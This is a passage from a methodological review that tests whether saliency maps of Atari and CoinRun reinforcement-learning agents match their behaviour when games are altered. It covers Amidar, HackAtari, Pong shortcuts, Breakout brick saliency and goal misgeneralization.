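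Enemy 1 does not fit the pattern. Its correlation after being moved was −0.126, with a p-value of 0.01. It was the most salient enemy, so it gave the most data. The published correlations and p-values imply roughly 400 measurements for enemy 1 and between 110 and 150 for each of the others. If the measurements were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for enemy 1 would run from about −0.22 to −0.03, which includes the −0.204 found in ordinary play. Its brightness also fell about seven times as steeply with distance when the researchers moved it as in ordinary play. The data for enemy 1 are therefore compatible with a real effect of distance.

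That effect might come entirely from the player's figure, which is almost always salient. When an enemy stands next to the player, a blur patch centred on the enemy also blurs the player, so the box around the enemy would look bright even if the network ignored the enemy. The object map, which avoids most of this overlap, showed no effect for enemy 1 (−0.001).

The table above omits the gradient-map results after the intervention because they cannot be right as printed. The paper gives 0 for every slope, correlation and p-value, but a correlation of exactly 0 has a p-value of 1. If the gradient was zero in every box, the correlation would be undefined. Atrey and colleagues take these zeros to suggest that distance has no impact on gradient saliency, but it is more likely that the measurement failed. The table for the blur map contains a similar but smaller error. It gives enemies 4 and 5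 a negative slope and a positive correlation, which is impossible in a regression with a single variable.

### Enemies that jump back

The claim about enemies also includes the agent avoiding collisions, but the experiment measured only saliency. Moving an enemy is not enough to test whether the agent avoids it. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching Amidar that its enemies travel in fixed loops, probably stored as a list of positions. If an experimenter moves such an enemy, it appears in the new place for a moment and then jumps to the next position on its list. One edited frame is enough to compute a saliency map, but it doesn't give the agent time to respond.

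Tosch and colleagues therefore changed how the enemies moved. They tested an A2C agent against enemies that followed their original loops, bounced around the board in a regular pattern, turned at random at each junction, or chased the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player to force a quick response.

The agent did surprisingly well in these close encounters, mainly because it pressed the jump button at the start, which lets the player pass enemies unharmed. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the original loops. Tosch and colleagues concluded that their agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies.

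An agent of this kind could survive by following a route that happens to be safe when the enemies keep to their loops, so it would have little use for an enemy's current position. If the agent in the saliency experiment played the same way, moving an enemy closer should not have made that enemy brighter on the map, and the maps that showed no effect were correct. But the two experiments used different agents. The test without jumps was also so severe that even an agent that watched for enemies might die quickly if several started beside it.

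### Inspection by hand

Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection of saliency maps both to form their hypotheses and to verify them. The objection is fair for Breakout, where the conclusion depends on judging by eye whether one bright patch resembles another. It is less fair for Amidar, where a program averaged the brightness in fixed boxes and calculated the correlations. The errors in the Amidar analysis came from reporting those numbers rather than from inspecting the maps.

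The objection applies more strongly to the hypotheses. Atrey and colleagues watched many episodes and chose behaviours that seemed atypical, interesting or already popular. Claims chosen this way may fail more often than ordinary ones, because people tend to notice patterns that are too neat. Three failures show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong, but not how often. To estimate that, an experimenter could choose objects and frames at random, edit each object in the game state, and compare the change in the agent's actions with the object's brightness on the original map.

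Huber and colleagues' automatic tests avoid this selection by hand, but they measure only the network's output. They can't replace experiments such as the score experiment, which followed the agent's play over hundreds of steps.

Atrey and colleagues note that their method would not work well for repeated edits on agents with memory, because these agents retain information from before the edit. This limit affects one of the best-known claims about Breakout. Greydanus and colleagues, whose agents had memory, reported that their agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, and that the tunnel's location then stays salient until the tunnel is finished. If someone moved the bricks halfway through a game, such an agent might keep aiming at the old tunnel from memory, so a fair test would have to start each game with the tunnel already in its new place.

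## Measuring what the agent does when the game is altered

Atrey and colleagues tracked the agent's reward when they falsified Amidar's score display, but for the tunnel and the enemies they measured only the brightness of the saliency map. Two recent lines of work have tested many Atari agents in altered games. In one, most of the agents failed after changes that people find easy to handle. The other compared saliency maps across training algorithms and found that the maps matched a weakness that was not visible in the game scores.

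### The procedure

Suppose a saliency map of a Breakout agent is bright on the bricks, and someone claims the agent relies on how the bricks look. Testing this claim takes five steps.

1. Choose one feature and write down what should happen. "Recolouring the bricks will lower the score" can fail. "Recolouring the bricks will affect the agent" hardly can.
2. Alter that feature alone. Compare the game's memory before and after the edit, and watch the next few frames, because the game may undo the change or move something else in response.
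3. Prepare a control change of similar size. For example, recolour about as many pixels of a wall that is dark on the map.
4. Run several agents that started training from different random weights, with many episodes for each.
5. Compare the agents' scores or choices of action in the ordinary game, the altered game and the control.

Suppose the agents average 400 points in the ordinary game, 120 with recoloured bricks and 380 with a recoloured wall. The losses are 70 and 5 per cent, so the bricks matter much more than the wall. If the recoloured wall had also lowered the score to 120, the agents might simply be unable to cope with any unfamiliar picture.

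Running more episodes does not make up for testing too few agents. If five agents lose 90, 85, 80, 10 and 5 per cent of their scores when the game is altered, the average loss is 54 per cent, which is not close to the loss of any one agent. Two of the five learned to play without the feature, and we could not discover that by running the first agent for a thousand more episodes.

Score is the obvious measure, but it is blunt. An agent can change many of its moves and still score the same, while one missed ball can end a game early. Comparing actions is more sensitive. The experimenter takes frames from ordinary play, has the game redraw each one with the feature altered, and computes how far the action probabilities move:

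½ Σ |pₐ − p′ₐ|

The change in an agent's behaviour can be measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between its action probabilities before and after the game is altered. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the agent switches completely to other actions. If the probabilities of three actions change from 67, 24 and 9 per cent to 33, 55 and 12 per cent, the distance is 0.34. In Pong, the probabilities of joystick actions that move the paddle the same way should first be added together. This measure misses effects that build up over many frames, so it is best to report the game score as well.

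### Games made easier

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, built a collection of Atari games altered by editing the console's memory while the original game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 makes every car black. Pong shows why the second step of the procedure includes watching the next frames. Cells 21 and 50 both contain the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only an edit to cell 21 has any effect.

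Their first experiment compared three PPO agents per game, each trained for 10 million frames, with at least three people per game. They also trained new agents on the altered games, which is a useful check that the games were still playable.

| Game and change | PPO, ordinary game | Same agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, ordinary and altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 and −12.2 |
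| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 and 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 and 6,149 |
| Boxing, player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 and −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 and 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 and 50,000 |

In the first four rows, agents trained on the altered game did about as well as agents usually do on the ordinary one. So the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is no harder to learn than the old one, and the original agents failed in it because of what they had learned. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that those agents follow a remembered pattern instead of navigating.

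The results for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong need a different interpretation, because even the agents trained on the altered games scored nothing. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, those points are gone, and an agent may never reach the joey by chance and discover that reward. The original agents' zero score is therefore evidence that they had not learned to rescue the joey, but not that they relied on a misleading cue on the screen.

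### The larger comparison with people

The collection later grew to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used 32 of these variations, across 17 games, to test six kinds of agent that learn from pixels. Other researchers had already trained most of the agents on the ordinary games for 200 million frames. Each kind of agent played 30 episodes per version. The game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes it harder to succeed with a memorised series of moves.

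For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online and included 128 of them in the final analysis. Each person practised the ordinary version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The table gives results for some of these games. IMPALA is an actor-critic agent with a more elaborate network than the other agents have.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
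|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Boxing, player's figure red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
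| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. Even IMPALA, the most robust of these agents, lost more than half of its performance in ten games.

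To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of an agent that moves at random. With M for a player's score and R for the random agent's score on the same version, the change is

[(M_altered − R_altered) − (M_ordinary − R_ordinary)] / |M_ordinary − R_ordinary|

The random agent scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO falls from 38.6 points above random in the ordinary version to 5.6 in the altered one, a loss of 85 per cent. People rise from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a gain of 55 per cent, although this is only three points per game. The formula makes small changes look large for weak players. In Boxing, people score −2.8 in the ordinary game, below the random agent's 1.5, so their apparent gain of 53 per cent does not show whether they adapted a skill.

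All the human participants played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, which may explain some of their improvement. Giving half of them the altered game first would have measured this effect. But practice can hardly explain the main result. Human scores show that the altered games were not much harder, yet many of the agents lost nearly all their ability to play.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that every failure reflects a shortcut, but this is less clear. With the red figure in Boxing, the agents may have learned to find their boxer by its brightness, which never varied in training. The new brightness may instead have disturbed the network in ways unrelated to finding the boxer. Recolouring the ring or crowd would have served as a control, but the study compares agents with people and includes no matched control changes.

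Another version of Freeway also stops all the cars, but at the edge of the screen, and it gave the opposite result. PPO scored 39, above its ordinary score of 31. MDQN, a variant of DQN, scored 40, compared with 0.4 in the first version. These agents can evidently cross a road without moving traffic, so their failure in the first version must depend on where the cars stand.

The Space Invaders result is more informative because the experiment included two sizes of the same change. The DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 in the ordinary game to 1,314 when the shields moved by one pixel and to 475 when they moved by three. Three pixels become only about 1.6 after the screen is shrunk to 84 pixels across. The PPO agent's score changed little, from 1,406 in the ordinary game to 1,533 with the one-pixel shift and 1,158 with the three-pixel shift. A saliency map could be bright on the shields for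 both agents, but the brightness would not show that the DQN agent needs the shields to be in exactly the same place.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest shortcut in these games is in Pong, where agents learn to follow the opponent instead of the ball. They can do this because the opponent moves down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above it.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that first turns the screen into named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and chooses its actions from those, so a person can follow its decisions. Researchers noticed that in Pong it chose its actions based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. The ball flickers on the Atari screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

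They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell sharply, both for this agent and for ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. The ball was still visible, so an agent that followed it should still have been able to play.

Training never includes a screen without an opponent, so the networks might have failed against an invisible one because the picture was unfamiliar. The "lazy enemy" version in the tables avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but leaving it where it hit the ball while the ball travels towards the agent. Every object looks normal and is in a normal place, and the only change is that the opponent doesn't follow the ball during that time. DQN and PPO still went from winning almost every point to losing most of them.

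According to Blüml and colleagues, saliency maps of PPO agents in Pong highlight the ball and both paddles. The network may well process all three objects, so the maps could be faithful. But they don't show the agent's strategy, so a viewer would be wrong to conclude from them that the agent uses these objects as a person would.

Pong agents learn the shortcut to different degrees. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, while the score of a PPO agent that saw only the objects, with the rest of the image masked, fell from 18 to 12. A finding about one Pong agent therefore needs testing before it is applied to another.

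These experiments measured scores, which show that the agents rely on the opponent's movement but not exactly how they use it. Recording the position of the agent's paddle would test this more directly. If the opponent hits the ball at row 60 and the ball arrives at row 120, an agent that copies the opponent will be waiting near row 60. It should miss by more when the ball travels farther up or down.

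### Bricks in Breakout

The Pong maps misled people who read them one at a time. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the best recent evidence that maps can be useful when researchers quantify them and test them against behaviour. For the paper's main experiment, Beylier, Selder and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average. All the networks had the same design up to the output layer. Throughout training, they measured how each agent's saliency was divided among the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score.

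At first, saliency in all the agents moved away from the bricks and the score and towards the ball and the paddle, and this happened before they played noticeably better. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose again to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO.

To test whether this mattered, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. They repeated the test after every million training steps, with ten episodes per agent, and calculated

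Δr = (r_altered − r_ordinary) / r_ordinary

where r is the average reward. An agent that falls from 400 points to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels.

| | A2C and PPO | DQN and QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Share of saliency on the bricks | about 20% | about 60% |
| Δr with recoloured bricks | about 0 | close to −1 during training |
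| Δr with recoloured score and wall | about 0 | about 0 |

QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400 points, so they would have looked equally good from the scores alone, but the maps showed a difference between them. The control also makes it unlikely that DQN and QR-DQN fail whenever any part of the screen changes colour.

However, the link between saliency and fragility rests on only four algorithms, which fall into two groups. Even if saliency and fragility were unrelated, two fragile algorithms out of the four would have a one in six chance of being the two with the most saliency on the bricks. Training ten agents per algorithm does not change this, because any other difference between the two groups could explain the result equally well.

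A second experiment partly addresses the problem. DQN and QR-DQN learn by repeatedly reusing past moves stored in a replay buffer, which A2C and PPO do not have. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this repetition makes agents depend on particular patterns of bricks, so they trained agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 moves. For DQN, the two larger sizes raised the bricks' share of saliency from about 25 to about 60 per cent, and agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. Saliency and fragility therefore changed together within one algorithm. But there were only three agents for each size, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

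Comparing agents that had the same training would also help. If the DQN agents with the most saliency on the bricks also lost the most points, neither the algorithm nor the buffer could explain the correlation.

The results of Blüml and colleagues do not fit well with this picture. When they turned all the bricks red, their DQN agent's score rose from 123 to 144. PPO, as expected, also lost nothing, going from 391 to 413. Another variant of DQN, i-DQN, fell from 259 to 103. The greyscale frames that the agents receive may partly explain the mismatch. A colour change affects the network's input only if the brightness changes, and red bricks may look much like the old ones in grey. The agents in the two studies also came from different training runs. Either way, the weakness that Beylier and colleagues found probably does not extend to every DQN agent and every new colour.

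The saliency measurement itself is open to doubt, because the form of relevance propagation used for the main results may depend only weakly on the network's output layer. Three other saliency methods confirmed the difference between the algorithms, but they do not settle this doubt, because Beylier and colleagues used them to measure effects on the last hidden layer and left out the output layer.

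The percentages also depend on the size of the objects. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in a home-made version of Pong, its share was substantially higher even before any training. A share of 60 per cent therefore does not show that an object accounts for three fifths of the decision, especially if the object is as large as the wall of bricks. Comparing algorithms on the same frames is sounder than interpreting a share on its own.

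Recolouring the bricks tests how the agent responds to their appearance, not what strategy it uses. An agent might score poorly after the change because it uses the bricks to decide where to aim, because it recognises its situation from familiar patterns of bricks, or because its units for tracking the ball respond wrongly to the new shade. Testing a claim about aiming would need an experiment like that of Foley and colleagues, who rearranged the bricks and timed how long the agents took to hit the one that remained.

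### Two balls in Pong

Beylier and colleagues also built three versions of Pong to see how rewards affect saliency. The first has the usual single ball. The second adds another ball that bounces around but carries no reward. In the third, the extra ball passes through the opponent's paddle, and the agent gains a point each time it hits that ball and loses one when it misses. In both two-ball versions, the opponent follows only the original ball.

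Across 50 A2C agents per version, the extra ball had more saliency than the original when it earned points and less when it was worthless. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Those trained with the worthless ball sometimes went for it, and their maps had also shown some saliency on it.

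This test comes closer to measuring strategy than recolouring does, because the agent has to choose between two objects. But we can mostly predict the choice from the rewards, without a saliency map. In the third version, the agent earns a reward every time it hits the extra ball, but earns one from the original ball only when that ball gets past an opponent that is always level with it. An agent that has learned the game well should therefore prefer the extra ball.

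The result for the worthless ball is more interesting, because the rewards give agents no reason to chase it. Beylier and colleagues interpret the chasing as an unintended strategy that the maps can reveal. The evidence for this would be stronger if the individual agents with the most saliency on the worthless ball also chased it most often. With 20 agents per version, the data for this comparison should already exist.

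The paper's account of the colour control is inconsistent. The main text says that swapping the colours of the two balls did not alter the agents' preferences. The appendix instead says that the researchers trained 20 new agents per version with swapped colours and found the same pattern of saliency. This result shows that the colours did not cause the difference in saliency, but not which ball those agents chose.

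### When the game state cannot be edited

When a game's memory is inaccessible, or nobody knows which cells to change, the simplest solution is to play the game by hand until it reaches an unusual position and then let the agent take over. Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, did this with Ms. Pac-Man because their software gave no access to the game state. In some of these positions, the agent failed to clear a pellet, and in others it repeated sequences of actions from its training.

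Positions that a person reaches by playing are real, since the game itself produced them. However, the person changes many things along the way, including the ghosts' positions and the remaining pills, so it is hard to tell which change caused the agent to fail. A few striking examples also don't show how often the agent fails. The experimenter could record many pairs of positions that differ as little as possible and count the failures in each.

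Editing the picture is more precise. The HackAtari software can replace any colour in any game by changing the pixels after the console has drawn them, although Delfosse and colleagues recommend this only for testing because it is slow. Editing pixels works well for colours, because the game's logic does not depend on them, but less well for objects, because the edit does not change the game's memory. For objects, it is safer to edit all four frames and record only the agent's next action.

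A third option is to generate the altered frame with another neural network. Olson and colleagues developed this approach for Atari agents, and *GANterfactual-RL* tested a later form of it. The network learns from many game images to produce a frame that resembles the real one but leads the agent to choose a different action. If the agent moves left on the real frame and right on the generated one, the differences between the two frames suggest what the choice depended on.

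This reverses the usual order, because the experimenter chooses the new action and the generator finds the change that produces it. The method can therefore reveal features that nobody thought of testing. But the generator may change several things at once, such as the position of an alien and the shape of a shield, when the agent reacted to only one of them. It can also draw a position that the game would never reach, or make a faint change to the pixels that happens to alter the network's output. The result is best treated as a hypothesis and tested by making each change separately.

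A fourth option is to retrain agents with the feature hidden throughout training and compare them with the old ones, as Song and colleagues did with the scoreboard in Sonic. The altered pictures aren't strange to the new agents, because they have never seen anything else. But this tests whether an agent can learn to play well without the feature, not whether the old agents relied on it.

In Pong, PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so an agent can learn to play well without an opponent that follows the ball. But agents trained on the ordinary game scored −12.6 against the lazy opponent, so they relied heavily on the opponent following the ball. From the retraining result alone, one might have concluded that the opponent's movement was unimportant.

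Beylier and colleagues used retraining in a task outside Atari, in which a simulated human arm presses one of four buttons. When the buttons were always in the same place, the agents had little saliency on them, and the researchers suspected that the agents were finding the buttons by the feel of the arm. They trained ten new agents with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres at random, and the new agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009). A gradient method showed a difference in the same direction, but it was inconclusive. The new agents also played far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, so the comparison is partly between skilled and unskilled agents. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested the suspicion directly.

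### Detecting a coin and going for it

An agent can detect a feature without making it a goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a running and jumping game where the player is supposed to collect a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so running to the end and going for the coin earn the same reward. As Delfosse and colleagues recount, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (di Langosco et al., 2022) showed that agents learn to run to the end of the level rather than to reach the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent can run past it.

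A saliency map made on the training levels could easily highlight the coin. The coin signals that a reward is close, so deleting it may well lower the network's estimate of the state's value. The map would correctly show the coin's effect on that estimate, but a reader who concluded that the agent wants the coin would still be wrong.

Separating the two possibilities takes two measurements. To test detection, the experimenter deletes the coin from many frames and checks whether the network's outputs change. To test pursuit, the experimenter moves the coin away from the end of the level and follows the agent's path. The moved coin must lie off the agent's usual route, for instance on a side platform, or the agent will pick it up by accident on its way to the end. For example, if deleting the coin lowers the estimated value from 9 to 5, but the agent collects a moved coin in only 10 of 100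 levels, then the agent detects the coin but does not pursue it.

To tell whether an agent is heading for the coin or for the end of the level, an experiment has to move the coin so that the two lie in different directions. Deleting the coin is not enough, because an agent that still runs to the end might be heading for the end or looking for the coin where it has always been.

Altering the game can test claims about what an Atari agent attends to. In Seaquest, a map may be bright on a diver that the agent then picks up, but the submarine may have been passing that spot anyway. The experimenter could place the diver above the submarine in half of the trials and below it in the rest, keep everything else the same, and count how often the submarine moves towards the diver. If the submarine rises equally often in both cases, the agent is not going for the diver, even if the map is bright there.
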